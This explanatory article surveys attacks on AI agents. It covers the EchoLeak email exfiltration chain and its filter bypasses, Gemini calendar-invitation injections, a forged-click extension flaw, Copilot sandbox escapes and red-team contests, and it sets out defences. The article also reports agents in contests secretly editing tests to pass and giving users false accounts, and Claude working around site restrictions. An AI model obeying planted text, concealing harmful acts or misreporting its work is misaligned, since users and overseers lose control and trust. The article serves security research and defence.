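# Cognitive exploits, stealth execution and cross-layer attacks in autonomous AI agents

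## How an AI agent is built, and what the three terms mean

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads and writes text. The program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening web pages, searching mailboxes, running code or paying bills, and returns the results to the model, which then picks the next step. A person sets the task and may approve certain steps, but rarely watches every step.

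Some of what an agent reads comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email or put up a web page. If that text misleads the agent, the agent acts for the stranger, using its owner's accounts and permissions. It may also save the text or repeat it to another agent, so that the damage appears somewhere other than where the text came in. Security researchers have studied such attacks since about 2023, and their vocabulary is still changing. Three terms cover most of the subject. A cognitive exploit is an attack that works through what the agent believes. Stealth execution is harm that looks like ordinary work. Cross-layer propagation is the spread of an attack from one part of the system to another. Defining these terms exactly requires first describing how an agent is built.

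### The agent loop and its six layers

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes a service-desk assistant that receives the complaint "I can't access my account". The assistant plans to verify who is asking, look up recent failed logins, confirm the account's status, start an approved reset procedure and record the work in the ticket. Each step takes at least one turn of a loop. At the start of a turn, the program running the model gathers the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, any saved notes, a list of the available tools and the results so far. Together these make up the context window, which is all the text the model can use to produce its next output. The model answers with either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a database lookup. The program carries out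 the call, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again.

The only information the model gets about the outside world is what the program puts in its context window. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an August 2026 announcement of a browser agent, says that a web page or an email reaches the company's model, Claude, as the result of a tool call. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a security analysis of the same product, says this result can be an outline of the page's buttons and text boxes (the accessibility tree), the raw text, or a screenshot. The outline and the raw text can contain words that never appear on the user's screen.

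*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into perception, brain, memory and action. Attacks also travel through two layers outside any single agent, the other agents it works with and the software it depends on, which brings the total to six.

| Layer | Takes in | Treats as reliable | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Requests, web pages, emails, documents, screenshots | The apparent origin of a page or file | Text in the context window |
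| Reasoning | The whole context window | Most of what stands there, whoever wrote it | A plan and the next tool call |
| Memory | Facts, preferences and notes from earlier work | Whatever it already holds | Text for later context windows |
| Tools | Tool calls | The agent's call as an expression of the user's wishes | Actions, and results for the next turn |
| Other agents | Messages and assigned tasks | Any colleague with valid credentials | Finished work and further messages |
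| Supply | Software packages, skills, updates | The publisher, usually once, at installation | The code and instructions that the other layers run on |

Several entries in the third column are assumptions that nobody tests while the system is running. For example, *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, April 2026) points out that A2A, a Google protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to each other, verifies who is sending a request but cannot check why, or whether the request makes sense from an agent in that role.

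### Why a model confuses instructions with data

A programmer can send a database the query and a customer's name separately, so that a name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. A language model receives everything in the window as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Zhang and colleagues trace the success of these attacks to that flat sequence, in which an order from the user and a sentence from a web page have the same form. Developers add markers to show where the user's words end and the web page begins, but the markers are also tokens. The model learns in training to weigh text differently on either side of them, and this learned behavior can fail.

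Piccardo and colleagues call this instruction-data ambiguity and regard it as inherent in how the models process language, so that no patch will remove it. A model that ignored every instruction in outside content would also be unable to handle requests such as "sort out whatever the landlord wants in this letter", where the letter is data but also contains the instructions.

How often this confusion leads to harm depends on the model and its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues cite AgentDojo, a test for tool-using agents, in which malicious tool calls succeeded in up to 47.7 per cent of cases with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models do much better. Anthropic retired one of its early tests because none of the attacks in it still worked on its newest models. It then used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who try to break a system on its maker's behalf. Without further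 safeguards, 17.6 per cent of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.8 per cent succeeded against the later Opus 5. Anthropic then added probes that scan incoming content and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5.

These are a company's figures for its own product, from a particular collection of attacks, and an attacker who fails can reword the message and send it again. The figures are still good evidence that the confusion has become rarer, but they can't guarantee that the next message won't cause it. The phrase "cannot reliably tell instructions from data" should mean only that there is no such guarantee.

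### The three terms

A cognitive exploit is an attack that changes an agent's beliefs, goals or plans through content the agent reads, without needing a flaw in conventional code. Here, an agent "believes" that a supplier has changed banks if it plans and makes payments as though the supplier had, whether or not the model has an inner life.

Piccardo and colleagues write an agent's planning as a function, *f*: (*S*, *G*, *M*) → *A*, which takes the agent's state *S*, goal *G* and memory *M* and returns a plan of action *A*. In their account, the attacker changes *f* into another function, *f*′, whose plans serve the attacker but still look normal. It is probably more exact to say that *f* stays the same, because an attacker who only supplies text doesn't change the model. The text introduces a false *S*, a substitute *G* or a planted *M*, and the same function then returns a bad plan. This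 also explains why switching to a fresh copy of the model doesn't fix the problem while the planted memory remains.

The best-documented cognitive exploit is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Piccardo and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account.

Stealth execution is harmful action that an agent takes with its legitimate permissions, without the user or the monitoring system detecting anything unusual at the time. A hijacked agent fits the description of what programmers have long called a confused deputy, a program with real authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. Because the agent is already logged in, the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. Whether an action is stealthy depends on the deployment's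 monitoring as well as on the attack. The same forwarded email may go unnoticed at a firm that monitors only failed logins but be conspicuous at one that reviews outgoing attachments.

Cross-layer propagation is the spread of an attack from the layer where it enters to other layers, each of which treats the previous layer's output as trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a poisoned document in an agent's knowledge base. The document misleads the agent's reasoning, and the agent writes and runs a harmful script, then emails it to other agents. By this definition, almost every injection that does damage is cross-layer, because text has to get from input through reasoning to a tool before anything happens outside the model. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe indirect prompt injection as a cross-layer attack from the start. The useful questions about a given case are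 how many layers the attack crossed and whether it spread beyond the first agent.

The three terms have no settled usage. Piccardo and colleagues' Agentic Kill Chain has four phases, modelled on the observe-orient-decide-act loop of military strategy: semantic infection (the attacker's text reaches the agent), cognitive compromise (the agent's plan goes wrong), agency propagation (other agents follow) and systemic execution (the harm is done). They use "action laundering" for a malicious act that appears in the logs as legitimate teamwork, which is close to stealth execution. Zhang and colleagues' Hierarchical Autonomy Evolution has three tiers, for agents that think, agents that act and agents that form groups, and propagation across layers is one of its principles. Abuadbba and colleagues' 4C framework sorts risks into Core, Connection, Cognition and Compliance.

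The three papers classify poisoned memory differently. Zhang and colleagues put it in their cognitive tier. Piccardo and colleagues put a poisoned document store in their first phase and a poisoned record of past experience in their second. Abuadbba and colleagues have a category named Cognition, for the integrity of beliefs, goals and reasoning, but they file memory poisoning and prompt injection under Core, with sandboxes and access rights. The promptware kill chain and the Layered Attack Surface Model divide the field in still other ways. Counts of "cognitive" attacks therefore cannot be compared across papers.

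### Jailbreaks, bugs and honest mistakes

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its maker's rules, whereas in a cognitive exploit the user is normally the victim. The harmful step in a cognitive exploit may break no rule, because it can be something assistants do every day, such as forwarding an email. Zhang and colleagues list jailbreaks under "cognitive hijacking", which is reasonable if one looks only at the model, since both attacks rely on persuasive text. The difference matters greatly for defence, because a model that never gives out dangerous information may still forward the wrong email.

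A conventional software flaw is a mistake in ordinary code, such as a missing check, that a programmer can fix. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes the implementation bugs that vendors fix from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes.

An honest model error occurs when an agent misreads a page or oversteps its task without an attacker steering it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use, and that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Such an error can do as much damage as an attack, and the logs may look much the same. To tell the two apart, investigators need to find the text that changed the agent's behavior and identify who wrote it.

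### The forged click

A finding made public in July 2026 is a borderline case between a cognitive exploit and a bug. Anthropic's browser agent, then called Claude for Chrome, is an extension that can read a user's mail and documents. In the spring, the security firm LayerX had shown that another extension could send the agent arbitrary requests, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Clicking a certain element of the claude.ai page starts a task.

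Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script. According to The Hacker News (2026), the firm Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome did not check that record, so any other extension able to run a script on claude.ai could forge the click and start one of the tasks. In the default mode, the user still had to approve before the agent could read the mail. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second. It also reported a setting that opens the agent's side panel with all permission checks off. Outsiders cannot currently reach that setting, but it would remove the approval step if another bug exposed it.

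The evidence for the flaw is good. Manifold demonstrated the trigger, and The Hacker News found the same code when it unpacked the current version. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report, saying the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem. There was no patch as of 14 July.

The attacker does not seem to have exploited any belief of the model. Anthropic wrote the prompt, and nothing in it is false or hidden. Ordinary code had already accepted the click as genuine, and the context window contained nothing that would have let even a perfect reader tell a forged request from a real one. Manifold got the same result with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, though three related models could share a weakness. One can still argue that the attack exploited a belief, since Claude starts work on the false premise that its user asked for the task, and Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt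 injection because the attacker causes a prompt to run. Manifold says that one added line, rejecting clicks from scripts, would close the hole. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) identifies the same gap in the earlier patch, which changed what a caller could ask but not who could ask it.

This was a conventional flaw that made the agent a confused deputy. In "Act without asking" mode it also allowed stealth execution, and the forged request passed from input through reasoning to the tools without being checked at any layer. An attack can thus involve stealth execution and cross several layers without being a cognitive exploit. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) treats the forged click and three other July attacks, one of them on an agent's memory, as a single flaw. In all four, an agent with privileged access serves the wrong person,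 but the forged click can be fixed with one line of code, and no one has a comparably simple fix for a false memory.

Two related cases did involve the model's judgement. CyberScoop reported that in the ClaudeBleed research, attackers got in through a code flaw, then removed the labels around sensitive information from Claude's input before asking it to share files. In The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (November 2026), Claude did not go along with a rogue extension's request until it received a second message written as if from the user.

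### One invoice through six layers

Piccardo and colleagues illustrate their framework with "The Poisoned Concierge", in which hidden text in a booking email leads a travel assistant to get a finance agent to empty a wallet. The scenario is constructed, although they describe it as a forensic trace. The simpler example below is also invented.

A joinery firm uses an AI assistant to handle its invoices. The assistant opens PDFs with a package installed a year ago, which is part of the supply layer. The package isn't malicious, but it extracts all the text in a file, including white letters on a white page, without recording which characters were invisible. An invoice for €8,400 arrives from a real supplier whose mailbox an attacker controls. The visible page is correct, but the attacker has hidden a line in the file announcing that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number.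 The firm could first catch the attack at the input layer, by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page or by using a package that flags invisible text.

The line then reaches the reasoning layer, and the assistant treats it as true. Because the line makes a false claim and gives no order, a filter that looks for commands inside documents would let it through. Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would be no safer, because the assistant's job is to read bank details off invoices. Strictly speaking, this is a cognitive exploit but not an indirect prompt injection. A rule about sources would help, under which an emailed document can establish what the firm owes but can't change where the money goes.

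Next the assistant saves the new account number to its notes on the supplier. The false account number now has persistence, meaning that it remains after the session ends. The payment for next month's invoice will also go to the attacker, even though that invoice contains no hidden line. A check on memory would hold any change of payee until a person confirms it. It would also record which document the change came from, so that someone could later find everything else that document altered.

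The assistant then uses its banking tool, with full authority, to pay. A classifier like Anthropic's, which compares the action with the user's request, might well not flag the payment, since the user did ask the assistant to pay this invoice. A cruder rule would do better by blocking any first payment to a new account until somebody has phoned the supplier on the number already on file.

Finally, the assistant tells the firm's accounting agent that the supplier has new bank details and that the invoice is settled. The accounting agent confirms that the report comes from the firm's assistant, updates the ledger and marks the books as balanced. The ledger matches the assistant's record because it was copied from it. The accounting agent could have caught the change by checking the bank details against a source that the assistant cannot edit. The day's logs show an authorised assistant paying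 a known supplier the correct amount, so the firm doesn't learn of the problem until the supplier sends a payment reminder.

Piccardo and colleagues propose three kinds of defence but do not test them. Context auditing tracks where each piece of text came from, intent verification asks an agent to justify a risky step, and circuit breakers are fixed limits on what the agent can do. They think a clever enough text can fool the first two but not a circuit breaker, because a circuit breaker does not depend on what any text means. In the joinery firm's case, the phone call is the closest thing to a circuit breaker, and it works only if the assistant has no permission to change the phone number on file.

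## Hidden instructions in an email and a calendar invitation

Researchers have run attacks like the one in the invented joinery firm example against assistants that businesses and households use. The people who found two of these attacks, both from 2025, have described them in detail. In one, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send company data to a stranger. In the other, a calendar invitation made Google's Gemini open the windows of an apartment.

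### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it something, it searches their mailbox, files and chats, along with the company's internal sites, and adds the passages it finds to the context window with the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can email an employee can therefore add text to the material Copilot searches, even though only employees can question it.

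Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public in June. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. "Zero-click" means that the victim only has to use the system as usual. The employee never has to open the email, but does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

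Microsoft's first protection was a classifier that looks for prompt injections in incoming content. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI, so the email read like an ordinary office request.

The email then had to appear in Copilot's search results. Retrieval systems commonly represent each passage as a point in a space, with passages on similar subjects close together, and fetch the points nearest to the question. A short email is a single point, so it is close to few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that the system would split into pieces, each with the same instructions under a heading on an everyday subject, such as staff leave. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". He did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked and gives no success rate, but he reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various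 topics.

Once in the context window, the instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address. Nothing blocked this step, because Copilot treated the stranger's email the same way as the company's own documents. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation" when text from outside the company causes the model to access data from inside, and thinks defenders should look for such violations directly.

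An attacker could get the data out by putting it in a web address, because the server that receives the request can record the whole address. Microsoft's software removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting notation that Copilot uses. It missed another Markdown style, which puts the address elsewhere in the text. At this stage, the victim would still have had to click the link.

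Browsers load images without a click, so Aim Labs had Copilot present the address as an image. Microsoft's last protection was a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and some of them would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service did not require this. The browser requested the image through Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, sending the data as part of the address.

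The email also included an instruction for its "recipient" not to mention the email, for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) say in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen something like a broken image. This was stealth execution by the definition used here, since the employee asked an ordinary question and the browser contacted only Microsoft.

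The link filter failed because it did not handle one notation, and the image policy failed because it left a relay open. EchoLeak was therefore a cognitive exploit that depended on conventional flaws to get the data out.

### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They also mention reports that Microsoft now strips the overlooked link style and embedded images from incoming external content, and lets customers keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings. The first change blocks the route EchoLeak used to send data out. The second makes it harder for an attacker's email to reach Copilot, but answers may then miss something a client wrote.

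Reddy and Gujral worked only from published material. According to their table of defences, labelling outside text as untrusted would not by itself have stopped the leak, but a stricter image policy would have. They attribute the table's entries to tests in one sentence, but write in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, so the entries are best read as predictions.

There are no known victims. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, marks the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, which makes the statement somewhat more credible, but outsiders must rely on the company's word. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while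 the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that took data from a production AI system. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, describes a flaw in the same product from February 2024, in which a phishing email led Copilot to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The victim had to click the link, a step that EchoLeak removed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

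*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes another 2025 attack, ShadowLeak, in which an email with invisible text led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the results. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the attack did not need the victim's browser, and the visit might leave no record on the user's machine or in the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August 2025, and here too there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

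### The invitation that waits for a "thank you"

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. In these products, one model, the orchestrator, talks to the user, makes a plan and assigns tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, household devices and the phone's apps. Google allowed only the orchestrator to start other agents and kept each agent's context private, so the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. These restrictions were meant to ensure that a malicious calendar entry could mislead only the calendar agent, but the sender of an invitation writes its title, and the output that the calendar agent passes to the orchestrator is largely a list of event titles.

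The attacker needs only the victim's email address. Many calendars accept invitations from anyone, a setting the researchers believe most people keep, so the event appears without the victim's agreement. When the victim later asks Gemini what is on this week, the calendar agent returns the event titles. The attacker's text then enters the orchestrator's context window, formatted to look as though the calendar data has ended and instructions have begun.

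The text contains an instruction for Gemini to have the home agent open the window when the user next says something like "thanks". Gemini reads out the week's events as usual, and the window opens only after the user thanks it. This is delayed tool invocation, in which outside text sets a condition that an innocent remark by the user later meets. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration by Rehberger, who used the method to alter Gemini's long-term memory.

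The delay means that Gemini reads the invitation in one turn and acts on its hidden instructions in a later one. While Gemini is handling the invitation, it uses only the calendar agent, as the user asked. When the home agent starts, the newest message comes from the real user and contains nothing suspicious. A safeguard that examined each turn separately could easily approve both. A confirmation prompt is more likely to stop the attack, because someone who has just said "thanks" will probably wonder why the assistant wants to open a window.

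The invitation also stays in the calendar. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt et al., 2026) classifies this as persistence that depends on retrieval, because the attack can start again whenever the user asks about events and Gemini fetches the invitation. "Promptware" means prompts engineered to behave like malware.

### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk in 14 scenarios and estimated the risk that would remain after a set of proposed defences, as follows.

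| Scenario | Risk at the time | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming the victim's video over Zoom; opening windows; leaking emails; a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meeting titles; phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Reading out abuse; switching on a boiler; switching lights; locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
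| Disinformation through long-term memory | Low | Very low |

The researchers tested the household attacks on real devices in their own space, using their own accounts. In the Zoom attack, Gemini used its Android permission to open other apps to join a meeting hosted by the attacker, who could then see video from the phone's camera. To leak meeting titles, the researchers used two invitations. The first led Gemini to compose a web address containing the titles, and the second led it to open that address the next time the user said "thanks". In their test, the request contained six titles.

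Three of the 14 attacks rest more on argument than on demonstration. The researchers rely on Rehberger's earlier work for disinformation, and they present phishing and the worm as things an attacker could do with techniques they had already shown. The other 11 are good evidence that such attacks could work on a commercial product, but they don't establish how often the attacks would succeed.

The ratings combine impact and likelihood, using a method adapted from a car-security standard. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Opening a window scored "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy, because someone outside could photograph the victim at home. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the attacker's equipment and skill. The researchers' descriptions give most scenarios an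 average of 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Even with a slightly lower average, ten scenarios would still be rated high or worse.

The published headline is that 73 per cent of the threats were high to critical, but 10 out of 14 is 71 per cent. The higher figure would fit 11 out of 15, perhaps because the researchers' table lists the Zoom attack twice, once for each delivery route.

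The estimates in the last column are less reliable. They assume that an attacker facing the proposed defences would need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level skill and up to a year of preparation. This lowers the likelihood average to about 1.17, just under the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If preparation took less than a month and nothing else changed, the average would exceed 1.2 and the four worst scenarios would be rated high again.

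The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google said it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter treatment of suspicious web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It also said it had rerun the original prompts, with many variations, to check that the defences held. The results of those tests come from Google itself. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

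The harm took different forms in the two cases. EchoLeak stayed in the data layers. Copilot searched, wrote an answer and left the browser to fetch an image, which would have copied company information to someone else's server. The Gemini attack passed from one agent through the orchestrator to another, whose tools acted on a building. An opened window can be shut again, though someone might have entered by then, whereas a leaked document can't be recalled. The Gemini attack used much the same technique to spam the user as to open the window, so what the attacker could do depended mainly on which tools Google had connected.

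### From a car's sensors into its reasoning

Harm can also travel in the opposite direction, from the physical world into an agent's beliefs. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, December 2025) analyzes a car with two agents. A personal agent works out what the passenger wants, and a driving strategy agent proposes how to drive. Fixed, non-AI rules then check each proposal against physical and legal limits.

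Both agents receive a summary of the scene rather than raw camera images or readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An attacker who alters a road sign or feeds the lidar a false echo can make that summary wrong but still consistent. The driving agent then plans around an obstacle that isn't there and becomes, for example, far too cautious. The plan passes the rule check because it breaks no limit. Eslami and Yu describe similar attacks that use faked messages between vehicles and roadside equipment, or false reports of the car's own speed or braking.

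As with the joinery firm's false bank details, the agent receives a false statement, with no command that a filter could catch. Eslami and Yu recommend comparing each sensor's readings with those of other sensors, with earlier readings and with maps.

Eslami and Yu rate the severity of 15 risks from a list by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. They give each risk one to four points for each of safety impact, stealth, persistence and distortion of the agent's goals, so totals run from 4 to 16. "Cascading hallucinations", in which an agent builds on an early false detail, scores 6 in a human-driven car whose agents have little independence and 15 in a self-driving car whose agents have a lot. They think a sensor attack would grow this way once it reached the agents. The scores are their own judgement, and their tables contain no ratings of the sensor attacks themselves.

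They also ran two small simulations with Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. One tested poisoned memory, and the other used a false roadside message giving a lower speed limit. The driving agent cut its target speed from about 90 to 36 kilometres per hour in one scenario and from 45 to 9 in a residential street, and the safety rules allowed both changes. Eslami and Yu treat such speeds as physically safe, which is debatable for a car doing 36 when the traffic around it is doing 90. Neither simulation used a real sensor or vehicle. They analyse how such an attack could unfold and report no attack on the road.

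### Flaws of the same kind in 2026

The team that discovered EchoLeak, now working as Cato AI Labs, found three more zero-click attacks that leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed them on 3 December 2026. As with EchoLeak, the attacker's email stays in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it to answer an ordinary question. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks send data out through an image address, a link in a saved file, and code that Copilot runs.

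Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian news report, gives more of Cato's findings. The image request passed through Bing, which relayed it to the attacker. In the second route, Copilot saved a file to the company's storage. Microsoft's background processes followed the link inside it one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file. In the third, code sent the data directly from an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, had no outbound network access.

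Cato reported the three routes between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. The Bing route is the most informative because, like EchoLeak before it, it used a trusted Microsoft service as a relay. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

Other flaws required the victim to do something. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) records a flaw from March whose official description matches EchoLeak's almost word for word, except that this one needed user interaction. In June, Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) reported an attack chain in Copilot's enterprise search that could steal emails, login codes and private company files after a single click.

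CoSnitch, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in August, also required the victim to click one link, which made Copilot run the attacker's prompt. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* says the researchers learned how to build the link by asking Copilot why it had refused their earlier requests. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the prompt could reach those too. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo* says that CoSnitch mainly affected the consumer version of Copilot, that Microsoft fixed it on 18 August, and that Varonis found no sign that attackers had used it. Microsoft had known about it since December 2025.

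In the ChatMate attack, the victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document to Copilot, and hidden instructions in it gave the attacker a two-way connection to the victim's assistant. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* traces the sandbox escape to a conventional flaw in Microsoft's cloud software. The sandbox where Copilot ran code had no internet access, but the machine underneath it did. The security firm Rubrik reported the problem in February 2026, Microsoft fixed it in April, and Rubrik presented it publicly in August.

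Microsoft fixed each of these chains by blocking a particular path, but a flaw in Copilot for Word was harder to fix. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), the researcher Håkon Måløy found that invisible text in a source document could make Copilot halve every financial figure in the report it was drafting. Copilot also copied the invisible text into the finished report. This was not a zero-click attack, because the user had to ask for a draft, and it falsified a document rather than leaking data.

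Microsoft first blocked Måløy's wording, then moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy says a reworded version worked the next day on the later GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, 144 days after reporting the attack, and says it still worked then. His experience also counts against the assumption that attackers would need months to get past new defences, though he tested a different product from the one Nassi and colleagues studied.

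This kind of flaw therefore still appears in current products. Almost all the 2026 evidence comes from Microsoft's assistants, but that is no reason to think other companies' assistants are safer. Several security firms examine Microsoft's assistants closely, and Microsoft publishes advisories for them even when customers have nothing to install.

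## A contest in which attacks had to stay hidden from the user

The EchoLeak and Gemini invitation demonstrations showed that such attacks can work, but not how often. In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, ran a public contest that measured this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful act and then reply to its user without revealing the attack.

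### How the contest worked

Each scenario began after the user had made a request and the agent had called its tools. The participant wrote the part of a tool's result that an outsider could control. In one scenario, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. A participant planted text in an existing review, disguised as a change in the platform's policy. The assistant posted a one-star review and told the user that the five-star review was up. In another scenario, text in a project's documentation led a coding agent to edit a test so that it would always pass. The agent told the user that the edit made the test more stable.

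Two judges examined the result. A program, the tool judge, checked whether the agent had taken the target action, for example by calling a particular tool with particular arguments. A language model, the prompt judge, then scored the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One common criterion, concealment, required the agent not to reveal any awareness of a malicious instruction. Another, false justification, required it to give the user an innocent reason for the act. Under the scoring guide, a score of 7 or more counts as a success.

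Under these criteria, an agent that openly reported running a command but described it as helpful maintenance could score full marks for concealment. Only 32 of the 41 scenarios used both judges, and seven had no judge for concealment. Dziemian (2026) therefore overstates the concealment requirement when he writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary on Gray Swan's website, that an attack counted only if the agent also hid the harm.

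An earlier and larger Gray Swan contest did not require attacks to stay hidden. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 succeeded. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke one of its rules, whether or not anyone could tell. Many of the attacks came from the person chatting with the agent, so there was no separate user to deceive. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. The two contests' success rates are not comparable because the contests used different scenarios and definitions of success.

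### Three ways for an attack to go unseen

The user may never see the attacker's instruction, because it is in white text, an unopened email or a tool result that the product doesn't display. The agent's reply may leave out the harmful act or make it sound routine. The logs may show only actions that the agent has permission to take. EchoLeak was hidden in all three ways, but an attack can be hidden in one way and not the others. For example, an agent may not mention a payment in its reply but still leave a log entry showing an unfamiliar account. It may also tell the user exactly what it did, even if its log looks normal.

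The contest measured only whether the final response revealed the attack. Its organisers assumed that users look at little else, and nobody tested whether a person would have noticed the planted text.

The contest also did not test whether a company's monitoring would have missed the acts. The tool judge found them in the record of the agent's actions, but only because the organisers had told it which action to look for, which a company's security staff would not know in advance. The prompt judge ignored the agent's reasoning text, and Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether monitoring that text, or the model's internal activity, would expose attacks that the reply conceals. The contest was judged on a single turn, so it could not test attacks that hide by waiting for a later session.

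### Success rates by model and type of agent

Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. For four of the models, the table gives the contest's success rate and the share of harmful acts that also passed the prompt judge. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, an estimate of how often the agent did the harmful act, whether or not it passed that judge.

| Model | Successful attempts | Harmful acts that also passed the prompt judge | Harmful acts, hidden or not (estimate) |
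|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2% |

On this estimate, Opus 4.5 did the harmful act at about four times its attack success rate. In roughly three out of four of those cases, its final turn failed the prompt judge because it either gave the user some sign of trouble or left out the false excuse that the scenario required. The last column is therefore more relevant to a company that cares about harm whether or not it is hidden. The gap between Opus and Haiku is also smaller in that column than in the headline rates.

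Success rates varied slightly with how participants asked the agent to conceal the attack. Attempts that gave the agent a script for its reply succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for those that told it to act silently. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants chose their own methods and a language model sorted the attempts into these groups, which overlap.

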